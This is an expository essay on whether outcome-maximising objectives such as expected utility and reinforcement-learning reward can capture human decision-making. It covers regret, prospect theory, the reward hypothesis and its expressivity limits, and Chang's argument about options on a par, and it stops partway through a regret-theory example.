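# The limits of outcome-maximising objectives as accounts of human decision-making

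## What an objective function scores, and what regret and narrative mean

An objective function gives a number that a decision-maker, or the process that trains a machine, tries to make as large or as small as possible. In economics and decision theory the number is usually expected utility, the probability-weighted average of the values of an action's possible results. In machine learning it is more often accuracy or reward. All of these score an action's results. People choosing under uncertainty also seem to worry beforehand about what they might miss, and to want a course of action to make sense as a story. Economists, psychologists and philosophers have argued since the 1950s over whether an objective built from outcomes can describe how people decide, and whether people ought to decide that way. People who build learning systems now face the same questions.

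### One choice, worked by expected utility

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* explains expected utility with a walker who must decide whether to carry an umbrella when the probability of rain is 0.6. Staying dry with free hands has a utility of 10, staying dry while carrying the umbrella has 5, and getting wet has 0. A utility is only a number for how strongly a person prefers a result, so it can cover comfort, money or somebody else's welfare.

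| | Rain (0.6) | No rain (0.4) | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Take the umbrella | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Leave it at home | 0 | 10 | 4 |

The expected utility of an act is the sum of the utilities of its possible outcomes, each multiplied by the probability of that outcome given the act. Taking the umbrella scores 0.6 × 5 + 0.4 × 5 = 5 and leaving it scores 0.6 × 0 + 0.4 × 10 = 4, so taking it is better. The result depends on the sizes of the gaps between utilities as well as their ranking. If the three utilities were 8, 4 and 2, in the same order of preference, taking the umbrella would score 4 and leaving it would score 0.6 × 2 + 0.4 × 8 = 4.4, so the walker should leave it.

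The 4 for leaving the umbrella is calculated only from the outcomes of leaving it, so it does not include the 5 that taking the umbrella would have brought in the rain. The walker compares the two options only after totalling each one.

Suppose a person must choose between two bets on the same coin toss. One gives 10 units of utility on heads and nothing on tails, and the other does the reverse, so each has an expected utility of 5. Someone who chooses the first bet and sees tails knows that the other would have won. If both bets instead win on heads, each still has an expected utility of 5, but the person has no reason to regret the choice, because the rejected bet always does exactly as well. A person who maximises expected utility is indifferent between any two acts that give the same outcomes the same probabilities, regardless of which states of the world produce which outcomes. The Stanford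 Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Descriptive Decision Theory* (2017) calls this property State Neutrality. It follows from the axioms about preference on which the statistician Leonard Savage built his theory of expected utility in 1954.

A defender of expected utility can reply that the walker may count "wet, with an umbrella in the hall at home" as a different and worse outcome than "wet, with no umbrella to bring". The outcome then includes the regret, and the formula still applies. But the value of getting wet now depends on what other options the walker had, and much of the theory's simplicity came from valuing outcomes independently of the alternatives.

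### Accuracy, reward, policy and return

To train a system for accuracy, engineers collect examples labelled with the right answers, such as 1,000 photographs of moles that doctors have marked harmless or dangerous. The system gives an answer for each photograph, and its score is the share of answers that match the labels, so 920 matches make 92 per cent. Training adjusts the system's internal numbers over many passes to improve the score, and engineers hope the improvement carries over to photographs outside the collection. In practice they usually train on a smoother measure that also takes into account the probability the system gave to the right answer, because the share of matches changes in jumps. Unless the designer adds weights, calling a dangerous mole harmless lowers the score as much as calling a harmless one dangerous.

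Reward suits problems in which nobody can supply the right answer for every situation. In reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning that uses it, the system tries actions and receives a single number, the reward, after each step. In a standard textbook example, a robot collects empty drink cans in an office. At each step it can search for cans, wait for someone to bring one, or return to its charger. It gets a reward of 1 for each can and −3 each time its battery dies and someone has to rescue it. A policy is the rule that determines what the robot does in each situation, such as "search when the charge is high, recharge when it is low".

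Suppose, using invented figures, that searching with a low battery has a 0.7 chance of leaving the robot running, in which case it finds two cans on average, and that waiting brings one can. The expected reward is 0.7 × 2 + 0.3 × (−3) = 0.5 for searching and 1 for waiting.

That covers only the next step, but training aims to maximise the expected return, which is the expected total reward over the whole run. Designers usually shrink later rewards by a discount factor γ between 0 and 1, so the return is R₁ + γR₂ + γ²R₃ + … If γ is 0.9, collecting one can at every step for ever gives a return of 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10. A trip to the charger earns no immediate reward but can still be the best move, because a full battery makes the next search safe.

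Expected return has the same form as expected utility, with rewards in place of utilities. If the robot searches and its battery dies, it receives a reward of −3. That reward does not account for the can the robot would have collected by waiting. The learning algorithm may well keep estimates of the value of both actions, but the reward is only for the action the robot took.

### Prospect theory and how it differs from regret

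Prospect theory, which the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky published in 1979, is the best-known rival to expected utility as an account of actual choices. In the version Tversky and Kahneman revised in *Advances in Prospect Theory* (1992), people value gains and losses from a reference point rather than their final wealth. Each further unit of gain or loss matters less than the one before, and a loss matters more than a gain of the same size. People also replace probabilities with decision weights, which are too high for small probabilities and too low for moderate and large ones. In *Noncooperative Human AI Agent Dynamics*, Waldner, Kungurtsev and Ashimosi (2026) simulated games between agents that maximise expected utility, representing AI systems, and agents with prospect-theory preferences, representing people. They list typical values for the theory's parameters, including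 a multiplier of 2.25 on losses. With those values, a gain of 100 is worth about 58 and a loss of 100 about −129, while a 1 per cent chance of a prize gets a weight of about 5.5 per cent and a 99 per cent chance about 91 per cent.

Regret compares an outcome with what another option would have given, whereas prospect theory compares it with a reference point. If the walker had no umbrella to take, and so no choice to make, getting wet would still be a loss measured from being dry. It would still sting as prospect theory describes, but there would be nothing to regret. The distinction can blur because the reference point is flexible. Waldner and colleagues note that it may come from past rewards or from expectations. Someone who took the rejected option's payoff as the reference point would be doing something close to regretting. In its standard form, however, prospect theory values each option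 separately, as expected utility does.

### Five meanings of regret

The word "regret" has at least five uses in this literature, and the umbrella figures (5 and 5 for taking it, 0 and 10 for leaving it) can illustrate all of them.

- *Felt regret* is the painful comparison of what one got with what one would have got by choosing otherwise, as when the wet walker thinks of the umbrella in the hall.
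- *Anticipated regret* is felt regret that a person foresees before choosing and that influences the choice.
- *Minimax regret* is the rule of choosing the action whose largest possible shortfall from the best available action is smallest; here it gives a tie, since either choice can fall short by 5.
- *External regret* is a learning algorithm's total shortfall, over many rounds, from the best single action in hindsight: over 100 walks with 60 wet days, always taking the umbrella earns 500, so an algorithm that earned 450 has an external regret of 50.
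- *Decision regret* is the expected return lost by choosing an action other than the optimal one, whatever luck then brought; for leaving the umbrella it is 5 − 4 = 1, even if the sun shines all day.

Much confusion comes from mixing up these senses of regret. On a sunny day, the walker who left the umbrella at home has a decision regret of 1 but feels no regret. An algorithm can have a large external regret without feeling or foreseeing anything. *The role of emotions in consumption choices* distinguishes regret after a decision, which can lead people to undo what they chose, from anticipated regret, which influences the choice itself. Regret theory, which dates from 1982, concerns anticipated regret. In this theory, an option's value depends on what the rejected option would have given in the same state of the world.

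This ambiguity in "regret" does most harm in the claim that people, or machines, should "minimise regret instead of maximising utility". Under one reading, both rules lead to the same choice. With perfect foresight, the walker would take the umbrella only when it rained, for an average of 0.6 × 5 + 0.4 × 10 = 7. Always taking the umbrella falls short of that by 2 on average, and always leaving it falls short by 3. Because the 7 is the same for every action, minimising the average shortfall always selects the same action as maximising expected utility. Minimising the *largest* shortfall can give a different answer. So can a theory in which one big disappointment hurts more than two small ones that add up to the same amount. Anyone arguing for regret has to specify which of these they mean before others can assess the argument.

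### Known risk and radical uncertainty

The walker had a figure for the chance of rain. Decision theorists use "risk" for choices where the chooser knows the probabilities, or at least has firm beliefs about them, and "uncertainty" for choices where the chooser does not. Savage meant his theory to cover both, using personal degrees of belief where the probabilities are unknown.

Daniel Ellsberg identified a problem with this in 1961. He described an urn with 30 red balls and 60 that are black or yellow in an unknown mixture, and asked people which $100 bets they preferred. Most preferred betting on red to betting on black, yet preferred "black or yellow" to "red or yellow", according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. The first preference implies that red is more likely than black, and the second implies the reverse. No assignment of probabilities fits both, so these people were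 not simply filling in the missing probability.

Still, everyone facing Ellsberg's urn knows that the ball will be red, black or yellow. When a chooser can list the possible states of the world but puts no probabilities on them, economists call the situation ambiguity, or deep or Knightian uncertainty. Dominitz and Manski (2025), in *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence*, point out that decision theory requires the chooser to specify the possible states in advance, so it deals in "known unknowns" rather than "unknown unknowns". Minimax regret needs no probabilities, but it still needs a list of states, because a chooser can't compute the largest shortfall over states they haven't thought of.

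Decisions are harder under radical uncertainty, when people cannot list the possible outcomes or give them probabilities. For example, a founder whose product nobody has yet seen cannot fill in the column headings of the umbrella table. Personal probabilities do not obviously help. Dominitz and Manski observe that because probabilities must sum to one, anyone who later recognises a new possibility has to lower the credibility of the states already listed, even without evidence against them. One proposal is that people then rely on a conviction narrative, a causal story about the future that makes them feel able to commit to an action.

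### How people choose and how they ought to choose

A descriptive theory is about the choices people make, and a normative theory is about the choices they should make. Expected utility has been used as both, and evidence against it in one role need not count against it in the other.

The classic evidence comes from the French economist Maurice Allais, who in 1953 considered two choices. The first is between $1 million for certain and a gamble with a 10 per cent chance of $5 million, an 89 per cent chance of $1 million and a 1 per cent chance of nothing. The second is between an 11 per cent chance of $1 million and a 10 per cent chance of $5 million. Many people take the sure million in the first case and try for the $5 million in the second. An expected-utility maximiser cannot do both, because the second choice is the first with an 89 per cent chance of $1 million replaced by an 89 per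 cent chance of nothing in each option. Since both options change in the same way, the preference between them should not change. In a 1974 experiment by Paul Slovic and Tversky, 17 of 29 subjects showed Allais's pattern. Tversky and Kahneman also gave 156 money managers a similar pair of problems, with payoffs tied to the next day's movement in the Dow Jones index, and 53 per cent made the combination of choices that expected utility rules out.

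Expected utility therefore fails as a description of how people choose, at least when the outcomes are plain sums of money. Whether it also fails as a norm is less clear, and Allais and Savage disagreed about it. Allais thought that the considered choices of reasonable people were evidence about what is rational, and that they were evidence against the rule. Savage had himself given answers that violate his axioms when Allais questioned him in Paris in 1952, but on reflection he kept the axioms and decided that his answers were a mistake, comparable to holding two contradictory beliefs. Most philosophers have stayed closer to Savage. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on rivals to expected utility, *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* (2022), still describes expected utility as the prevailing theory of instrumental rationality, which concerns how to choose means to one's ends.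 The entry lists infinite value, goods that resist comparison, imprecise probabilities and aversion to risk as the four major challenges to the theory, and does not list regret separately.

### Four views and what divides them

Many reinforcement learning researchers hold that a single reward signal can express any goal, given certain axioms about preference. Regret theorists hold that people value an outcome by comparing it with what they gave up to get it. Some decision theorists and algorithm designers go further and treat minimising regret as a sound objective regardless of what people feel. Researchers who study narrative hold that when probabilities are unknown, people act on stories about the future.

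These views conflict less than they first seem to, because some describe how people choose and others recommend rules for choosing. Regret theory could be true of nearly everyone even if minimax regret were a poor rule for a planner. The real disagreements are over three narrower questions. The first is whether the value of a result depends on the result alone or also on the forgone alternative, and, if it depends on both, whether a designer can fully capture it by including the alternative in the reward. The second is whether the chooser can list the possible states at all, which both expected utility and minimax regret require. The third is whether choosing by regret or by story, if people do choose that way, is a reason to build machines that do the same or a weakness that designers should leave out.

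## The case that one reward signal can express any goal

In 2004 Richard Sutton, co-author of the standard textbook on reinforcement learning, proposed the reward hypothesis. It holds that every goal or purpose can be "well thought of" as maximising the expected total of a single number that an agent receives step by step. If Sutton is right, a designer can in principle express any goal for a machine, from collecting empty drink cans to creating a just society, by assigning a reward to each step so that the policy with the highest expected total is also the one that best serves the goal.

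Sutton and three colleagues at the AI company DeepMind later went further, proposing in *Reward is enough* (Silver, Singh and colleagues, 2021) that intelligence itself, including perception, language and social skill, can be understood as serving the maximisation of reward. For example, a squirrel that minimises hunger has to recognise good nuts, remember where it buried them and mislead rivals about the location. An agent that earns +1 for every round pebble it collects might study tides, persuade people to help and found a company. Their main evidence is AlphaZero, a program whose only reward in a game of Go was +1 for winning or −1 for losing at the end. It still learned openings, tactics and endgames, which earlier researchers had treated as separate problems.

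Silver and colleagues warn against confusing the two hypotheses. Sutton's is about whether every goal can be expressed as a reward, while theirs is about which abilities an agent develops by pursuing one. An agent rewarded for collecting pebbles could become very clever even if most human goals could not be expressed as rewards. Every goal could also have a reward that expresses it but that no known method could learn from. Whether outcome-maximising objectives can capture what people want depends on Sutton's hypothesis, and there is a theorem about it.

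### Goals as preferences over histories

The phrase "well thought of" is vague, so *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (Bowling, Martin and colleagues, 2022) first defines a goal. A history is the sequence of everything an agent observes and does, such as "grey sky, take umbrella, rain, walk on". A goal is an ordering of histories from worse to better, and also of lotteries over histories, because the world and the agent may be unpredictable. The goal doesn't include a description of how the world works. The weather helps determine which histories are possible, and the agent has to learn how to bring about the good ones. One policy is at least as good as another if, from some point in time onwards, the lottery over histories it produces is always at least as good. The reward hypothesis is then the claim that, for every such ordering, there is a reward whose expected total ranks policies in the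 same way.

Whether that is true depends on what the ordering is like. In the 1940s the mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern set out axioms for preferences between lotteries, which Bowling and colleagues take over in this form:

- *Completeness*: a person can compare any two options. Someone offered an apple or a banana may prefer either or be indifferent, but cannot have no view.
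- *Transitivity*: someone who likes apples at least as much as bananas, and bananas at least as much as chocolate, likes apples at least as much as chocolate. Regret theory allows people to break this axiom.
- *Independence*: someone who prefers an apple to a banana also prefers a coin that pays an apple on heads and chocolate on tails to a coin that pays a banana on heads and chocolate on tails, however the coins are weighted, so long as both have the same weighting. Allais's subjects broke this one.
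- *Continuity*: if the apple is best and the chocolate worst, some chance of the apple rather than the chocolate is exactly as good as a banana for certain.

Von Neumann and Morgenstern proved that a person's preferences obey all four axioms if and only if each outcome can be given a utility such that the person always prefers the lottery with the higher expected utility. The break-even chances determine these utilities. If chocolate is set at 0 and an apple at 10, and the person is indifferent between a banana and a 70 per cent chance of the apple and chocolate otherwise, the banana has a utility of 7. The zero and the unit are arbitrary, but once they are chosen, the person's preferences fix every other utility.

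### A reward that remembers everything

From a utility over histories it is one step to a reward. Write h for the history so far, t for the latest step and u for the utility. The reward is then the change in utility that the step brings about:

r(t; h) = u(h followed by t) − u(h)

Suppose a morning without coffee is worth 0 to someone, a morning with one cup is worth 10, and a morning with two is worth 6, because the second cup brings on the jitters. If each cup's reward is the change in utility it causes, the first earns 10 and the second −4. These rewards add up to 6, the utility of the whole morning. The same works for any history, because each intermediate utility is added once and subtracted once. A reward can therefore express any preferences that obey the four axioms, and Bowling and colleagues regard the hypothesis in this form as trivially true.

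A reward over histories is also close to useless for building anything. Whoever assigns the reward has to remember the entire history, and Bowling and colleagues point out that no agent or observer with limited memory can do so in general. The number of possible histories also grows rapidly with their length, so a learner will rarely meet the same one twice. Kloumann and Tygert (2020), in *An optimizable scalar objective value cannot be objective*, describe the degenerate case, in which any behaviour maximises the function that equals 1 for what actually happens and 0 for everything else. Nobody can use that function to choose, because nobody knows it until afterwards. A reward over histories is less empty, because a designer can write it in advance and the four axioms still rule some goals out. But the designer must value every possible history before giving the first reward, and doing so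 is most of the problem that the reward was meant to solve.

### Rewards that depend only on the latest step

Engineers normally use a Markov reward, such as 1 for each can, which depends only on the latest step. Bowling and colleagues showed that this kind of reward requires a fifth axiom, which they call temporal γ-indifference.

The simplest case has a discount factor γ of 1. A coin will decide whether you get a good dinner or a poor one, and you must attach a ten-minute wait to one of the two results before the toss. The axiom requires you not to care which. You face the same chance of waiting either way, and the wait is not allowed to be any worse for coming before the good dinner. When γ is below 1, a step in front of a history shrinks the importance of what follows, so you would rather put the wait before the poor dinner, and the axiom adjusts the odds to compensate. In general, for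 any step t and any two lotteries A and B over histories, these two mixtures must be equally good:

- t then A with probability 1/(1 + γ), and B with probability γ/(1 + γ);
- t then B with probability 1/(1 + γ), and A with probability γ/(1 + γ).

Here γ may differ from step to step, as long as it stays between 0 and 1. To see what the axiom buys, let B be the empty history, in which nothing happens, and give it a utility of 0. Setting the expected utilities of the two mixtures equal and multiplying by 1 + γ leaves

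u(t then A) = u(t) + γ × u(A)

We can call u(t) the reward for the step. The value of a history is the reward for its opening step plus a discounted value for the rest. Applying this rule repeatedly to the rest gives the familiar return, a discounted sum of rewards, except that the discount can vary. By the full theorem, a preference ordering has a Markov reward of this type if and only if it obeys all five axioms. Bowling and colleagues have also written the proof in Lean, a language in which a computer checks each step. They also give an efficient algorithm that recovers the rewards and discounts from a person's rankings and break-even chances.

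The coffee drinker fails the test. One cup is worth 10 and two are worth 6, so the rule requires 10 + γ × 10 = 6, which makes γ equal to −0.4. The obvious repair is to treat "first cup" and "second cup" as different steps, which can then earn 10 and −4 without either reward depending on what came before. Bowling and colleagues allow for this by letting the designer, who may see more than the agent does, keep a record of past steps and set the rewards accordingly. This moves the memory from the reward into the description of the situation, and somebody has to know in advance what to record.

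The theorem establishes an equivalence, but it does not show whether anybody's goals obey the axioms, and Bowling and colleagues decline to call the hypothesis simply true or false. They consider the evidence from Kahneman, Tversky and others that people's choices violate the axioms. They answer that expressing a goal differs from the behaviour that emerges in pursuing it, so a person may have a coherent goal and pursue it badly. That is a fair defence, but if no pattern of choices can count against the hypothesis, then the hypothesis is a standard for what counts as a goal and cannot also serve as an account of how people choose.

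### A task that defeats every Markov reward

In *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021) started with tasks a designer might want done and asked whether a Markov reward could express them. One of their examples has two states and two actions. The agent must choose a different action in each state, but it doesn't matter which action it chooses in which state.

Suppose a robot goes back and forth between a kitchen and a lounge and plays either jazz or classical music in each. Its owner wants different music in the two rooms. Let the reward be *a* for jazz in the kitchen, *b* for classical in the kitchen, *c* for jazz in the lounge and *d* for classical in the lounge.

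| Kitchen | Lounge | Reward for one round | Acceptable? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jazz | Classical | a + d | Yes |
| Classical | Jazz | b + c | Yes |
| Jazz | Jazz | a + c | No |
| Classical | Classical | b + d | No |

The two acceptable totals add up to a + b + c + d, and so do the two unacceptable ones. The owner therefore cannot pick numbers that make both acceptable policies beat both unacceptable ones. If both acceptable policies are optimal, both unacceptable ones are too. Discounting does not change this, since it only scales the lounge rewards by a constant.

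The same thing happens with a robot on a grid that may pick any direction but must always move in that direction. Abel and colleagues also drew random sets of acceptable policies in small artificial worlds, 200 for each setting, and tested whether a reward could single them out. The failures were not isolated cases, since nearly every setting had some sets with no such reward, and the share that had one fell as the acceptable policies became less alike. But people do not pick their goals at random, so a designer cannot use these shares to estimate how often a real task will fail.

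Bowling and colleagues reply that the task violates the fifth axiom and that memory again solves the problem. A robot that keeps track of what it played in the last room can earn a reward for changing the music. This answers the example, but memory does not obviously resolve another result from Abel and colleagues. Some tasks have a suitable reward for each of two environments but no single reward that works in both. A designer who does not know which environment the agent will inhabit may be unable to write a suitable reward.

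### Several objectives, risk and lost options

Whether one reward signal can express any goal depends on what "express" means. If the designer already knows which action the agent should take in each state, rewarding those actions will always make that policy optimal. In *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*, Skalse and Abate (2024) use a stricter standard. They require the reward to rank all policies correctly, because training seldom finds the best policy in complex environments, and the reward must then distinguish the better of two imperfect ones. They found that Markov rewards cannot meet this standard for most of the tasks in three broad classes.

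A multi-objective task has several reward signals and a rule for trading them off. An autonomous taxi, for example, should be safe, punctual and energy-efficient. Skalse and Abate proved that a single Markov reward can express such a task only when the rule amounts to giving each signal a fixed weight. This excludes putting safety strictly first and using speed to break ties, because under any fixed weights a large enough gain in speed makes up for a small loss of safety. It also excludes ranking policies by their worst score, and maximising one signal while keeping another above a threshold, except in degenerate cases where only one signal matters.

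Even a reward that depends on the full history can fail to express a goal with a threshold, because thresholds can violate the independence axiom, as Bowling and colleagues acknowledge. Suppose a delivery firm wants to make as many deliveries as possible while keeping its average emissions at or below 10 units a day. Vans make 50 deliveries a day and emit 10 units. Lorries make 80 and emit 12, which is over the limit, so the firm must prefer vans. Now suppose that on half its days, chosen at random, the firm will use bicycles, which make 10 deliveries a day and emit nothing. Vans and bicycles average 30 deliveries and 5 units, while lorries and bicycles average 45 deliveries and 6 units. Both combinations are within the limit, so the firm should now choose lorries because they allow more deliveries. Mixing the same third option into both choices has reversed the firm's preference, which independence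 forbids. Since regulators often set limits on averages, it seems at least as reasonable to conclude that the axiom leaves out some of what people mean by a goal as to conclude that the firm has no coherent goal.

In risk-sensitive tasks, the agent should care about more than the average return. Skalse and Abate give the example of preferring a reliable 5 to an even chance of 11 or nothing, although the gamble averages 5.5. Economists model such caution with a utility that flattens out as the total grows. Suppose the owner of the can-collecting robot values a haul at the square root of the number of cans. One can is worth 1 and two are worth about 1.41, so the second adds only about 0.41. A Markov reward cannot be smaller for the second can unless the state records that it is the second. Skalse and Abate proved that if two Markov rewards rank every possible course of events the same way,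 their returns differ only by an added constant and a positive scale factor. Their proof applies to discount factors of at least 0.5, which covers nearly all practical work. No Markov reward's return can therefore be a flattened version of another's, which rules out the standard risk-averse utilities. Silver and colleagues had listed "risk-averse utilities" among the things a single reward can represent, but that is true only if the reward or the state description keeps a running total.

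Valuing cans by their square root obeys von Neumann and Morgenstern's four axioms and breaks only the fifth axiom, so a reward can express this preference once memory is added. The choices of Allais's subjects break independence, which is one of the four, so no reward can fit them, even with memory, as long as the outcomes are plain sums of money.

Skalse and Abate call their remaining class modal tasks. Here the designer judges the agent partly by what it could have done, as in the instruction "you should always be able to return to the start", which requires only that the agent be able to return, whether or not it does. Such instructions are useful when a simulator may understate the dangers, because an agent that avoids states from which an accident is possible has more margin than one that avoids only accidents. If an environment is fully known, a designer can list the states from which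 the agent cannot return and penalise them. But Skalse and Abate proved that no ordinary reward expresses a genuinely modal task in every environment, and listing these states by hand defeats the purpose of a method meant for environments that nobody has mapped.

Modal tasks require more of the designer than the coffee or music examples do. Imagine two walks in which the robot sees and does exactly the same things, but in one of them a door has locked behind it unnoticed. If a goal ranks only what the robot observes and does, the two walks must have the same value. Bowling and colleagues also allow goals that rank what the designer observes, so a designer who can see the door may value the walks differently and reward the robot accordingly. If the designer cannot see it either, the goal cannot reflect the difference. Similarly, if someone cares about what a rejected option would have brought,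 a reward can reflect that outcome only if the designer's observations reveal it.

An earlier workshop paper by Skalse and Abate, *The Reward Hypothesis is False*, is mathematically compatible with Bowling's theorem despite its title. Skalse and Abate hold the description of the world fixed and ask what a Markov reward can express within it, whereas Bowling and colleagues let the designer enrich the description. Machines can sometimes learn tasks that such a reward cannot express, and Skalse and Abate cite special-purpose algorithms for problems in all three classes. A general replacement for reward seems to be missing. *On the Expressivity of Objective-Specification Formalisms in Reinforcement Learning* (Subramani, Williams and colleagues, 2023) compared 17 ways of specifying an objective and found none that was both dominant in what it could express and straightforward to optimise with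 current techniques.

### The case for keeping objectives apart

In *Scalar reward is not enough*, Vamplew, Smith and colleagues (2021) reply to Silver and colleagues. They accept that intelligence may consist in maximising reward, but deny that the reward should be one number. They argue that an agent should receive a separate reward for each objective and combine them only when it acts.

One of their reasons is that weighted sums miss good compromises. Suppose a taxi has three driving styles. One scores 10 for safety and 0 for speed, another scores 0 for safety and 10 for speed, and a moderate style scores 4 for each. If the weights add up to 1, the moderate style always scores 4, while the better of the two extremes always scores at least 5. No weights make the moderate style score highest, though many passengers would choose it. Picking one of the extremes at random for each ride would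 average 5 for both safety and speed, but every ride would be either reckless or very slow.

Their argument from flexibility doesn't depend on the axioms. A household robot that has learned separately how its actions affect cleanliness and noise can change its behaviour almost at once when a baby arrives and quiet becomes more important. A robot trained only on the combined score can't separate out the part that came from noise, so it has to learn again. This is a good engineering reason to keep objectives separate, even when a single number could express the owner's wishes on any given day.

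The argument from biology is weaker, because separate signals in the brain are evidence about how animals compute their choices and do not settle whether those choices fit a single scale. Vamplew and colleagues observe that evolution selects only for reproductive success, but that animals pursue food, water, company and sex through separate systems, with no sign of an overall objective inside the animal. They conclude that no single reward could combine pain and hunger, because pain needs a response now and hunger can wait for hours or days. But a single number can rise steeply with pain and slowly with hunger, and an animal that is both hurt and starving still responds to one or the other.

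Each side also claims to have the more general theory. Silver and colleagues regard multi-objective learning as a special case that a general method for maximising reward would also solve. Vamplew and colleagues argue that a single reward is just a list of rewards with one entry, so a method for lists also covers single rewards, but not the reverse. As a matter of logic, Vamplew and colleagues are right. But Bowling and colleagues add that every extra goal a list can express breaks at least one of the axioms, so the value of the extra generality depends on whether breaking them is acceptable.

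### Choices that no number settles

Philosophers have attacked completeness harder than any other axiom, although it looks the least controversial. *Hard Choices and Hard Limits for Artificial Intelligence* (Goodman, 2021) builds on the philosopher Ruth Chang's argument that two options can be comparable even when neither is better and they are not equally good. Chang calls such options "on a par" and a choice between them a hard choice.

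Chang gives the example of choosing between apple pie and lemon sorbet on taste alone. You have tasted both, and neither seems better. If they were equal, any small improvement to one would make it better than the other. Whipped cream improves the pie, yet you may still not find the pie with cream better than the sorbet, so the two were not equal. No assignment of numbers can reproduce this. If pie and sorbet are both worth 7 and cream adds any value, the pie with cream must score higher than the sorbet.

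One could object that you are merely unsure how much you like each dessert. Chang answers that you have tasted both, and that there is no further fact about your own taste for you to be ignorant of. This is persuasive for desserts but less so for careers or cities, where a person may well be guessing what each would be like.

Goodman applies the argument to the objective functions that machine learning requires. If some human values are on a par, there are goals that no such function represents. Parity also creates a problem for inverse reinforcement learning, the attempt to work out a person's reward function from their behaviour. Someone who takes the pie reveals only that they took it. An algorithm that infers "pie is at least as good as sorbet" adds a ranking that did not exist. Chang thinks that people resolve hard choices by committing themselves, which creates a new reason, so the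 algorithm would be trying to infer a reason that the person had not yet created.

Goodman uses fairness in hiring as a practical example. Researchers have proposed more than twenty definitions of a fair algorithm and proved that three plausible conditions cannot, in general, all be met at once. Goodman concludes that the definitions are on a par, and that people, not machines, must commit to one. The incompatibility alone does not show that they are on a par, because one of two conflicting definitions can still be better. Still, nobody has found a scale for ranking them.

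Some reinforcement learning researchers have taken up the point. In *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning*, Abel, Ho and Harutyunyan (2024) ask what common currency could measure both a walk on the beach and eating breakfast. They want designers who write down a reward to know which goals it rules out, and to stay open to other ways of describing goals, but they do not want the field to abandon reward. The shift is notable because Abel also co-wrote *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*.

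That paper had already separated indifference from having no preference, cited Chang on justice and mercy, and noted that the economist Robert Aumann developed a utility theory without completeness in 1962. A more practical reply is that a machine has to do something, and it makes no mistake by serving either pie or sorbet if the two really are on a par. A designer can fill the gaps in an incomplete ranking with arbitrary numbers without reversing any preference that somebody holds. This seems to me a sufficient answer for desserts. The arbitrary number does more damage with definitions of fairness, because it settles a question people had not yet decided, and the finished objective function doesn't show that there was a choice.

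## The case that people compare outcomes with what they gave up

Regret theory describes people who can rank any two options but whose rankings may run in a circle, with A preferred to B, B to C and C to A. It keeps the completeness axiom, which someone who cannot rank pie against sorbet violates, but drops transitivity, which most theorists in 1982 treated as fundamental to rationality.

Regret theory began with a conversation at a tea break in 1981, as Sugden (2015) recounts in *The history of 'Regret Theory'*. Graham Loomes, a research officer at the University of Newcastle, asked his colleague Robert Sugden why economists treat transitivity as an axiom. Sugden replied that he thought there was no real justification. Savage himself had proposed a minimax regret model in 1951 that was internally consistent even though it could produce preference cycles. Loomes then read Kahneman and Tversky's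 work on prospect theory and used regret to sketch a different explanation of their results. *Econometrica* rejected the resulting paper, and the *Economic Journal* published it in December 1982. David Bell and Peter Fishburn independently published very similar theories the same year.

Bell argued in *Regret in Decision Making under Uncertainty* that expected utility seems to fail because economists describe outcomes only in money. After a decision, a person may learn that another option would have paid more and regret the choice. Someone willing to give up some money to avoid that regret will make some of the choices that economists had regarded as paradoxical.

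### Choiceless utility and the formula

The theory first assigns each result x a value that leaves out regret. Loomes and Sugden called this value choiceless utility, written C(x). It is the pleasure a person would get from x if they received it without choosing it.

Now suppose the person chose an option that gave x and knows that the rejected option would have given y. Their satisfaction is C(x) + R[C(x) − C(y)]. The second term is negative when they did worse than they might have (regret) and positive when they did better, which Loomes and Sugden called rejoicing. If they had chosen the other way, their satisfaction would have been C(y) + R[C(y) − C(x)]. Write d for C(x) − C(y). The advantage of having chosen x is then

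Q(d) = d + R(d) − R(−d)

Q(−d) is always −Q(d), because swapping the two options turns an advantage into an equal disadvantage. To choose between two acts A and B, the person works out this advantage in each state of the world, weights it by the state's probability p and adds up the results. A is at least as good as B if and only if

Σ p × Q[C(A) − C(B)] ≥ 0

If we treat the walker's earlier utilities of 0, 5 and 10 as choiceless utilities, taking the umbrella is better by 5 if it rains and worse by 5 if it stays dry. The sum is 0.6 × Q(5) − 0.4 × Q(5), which is positive, so the walker takes the umbrella, as before.

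If Q is a straight line, regret makes no difference to any choice, and a person still chooses the act with the higher expected utility. With Q(d) = d, the walker's sum is 0.6 × 5 − 0.4 × 5 = 1, which is the gap between the expected utilities of 5 and 4. The sum equals this gap for any two acts, because the average of the differences equals the difference of the averages. Stronger regret doesn't change the choice either. If R(d) = 2d, so that missing out on something hurts twice as much as having it pleases, then Q(d) = 5d, and multiplying every term by 5 cannot change the sign of the sum.

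Regret changes choices only if Q is curved. Regret theorists assume that Q is convex for gains, so that one gap of 30 counts for more than three gaps of 10. They call this regret aversion, although it is specifically an aversion to large regrets. Evidence for the theory therefore has to show that large regrets weigh disproportionately more than small ones, not just that people feel or even dread regret.

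Bleichrodt, Cillo and Diecidue (2010), in *A Quantitative Measurement of Regret Theory*, devised a way to measure C, the pleasure of something unchosen, from choices alone. They give a person a series of choices between two bets on a coin toss. One bet pays €20 on heads and €17 on tails. The other pays €13 on tails, and they adjust its payoff on heads until the person finds the bets equally good. If that payoff is €25, the advantage of €25 over €20 must balance the advantage of €17 over €13. They then replace the €20 with €25 and repeat the procedure. If the payoff this time is €31, the advantage of €31 over €25 balances the same €17 over €13. Since Q always rises with the gap, the steps from €20 to €25 and from €25 to €31 must be equal in choiceless utility, whatever the shape of Q. Once they have enough equal steps, they can vary the probabilities to trace Q as well.

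### Four tickets that run in a circle

Imagine a spinner that stops on red, blue, green or yellow with equal probability, and four tickets that pay as follows, in pounds.

| Ticket | Red | Blue | Green | Yellow |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| W | 30 | 20 | 10 | 0 |
| X | 20 | 10 | 0 | 30 |
| Y | 10 | 0 | 30 | 20 |
| Z | 0 | 30 | 20 | 10 |

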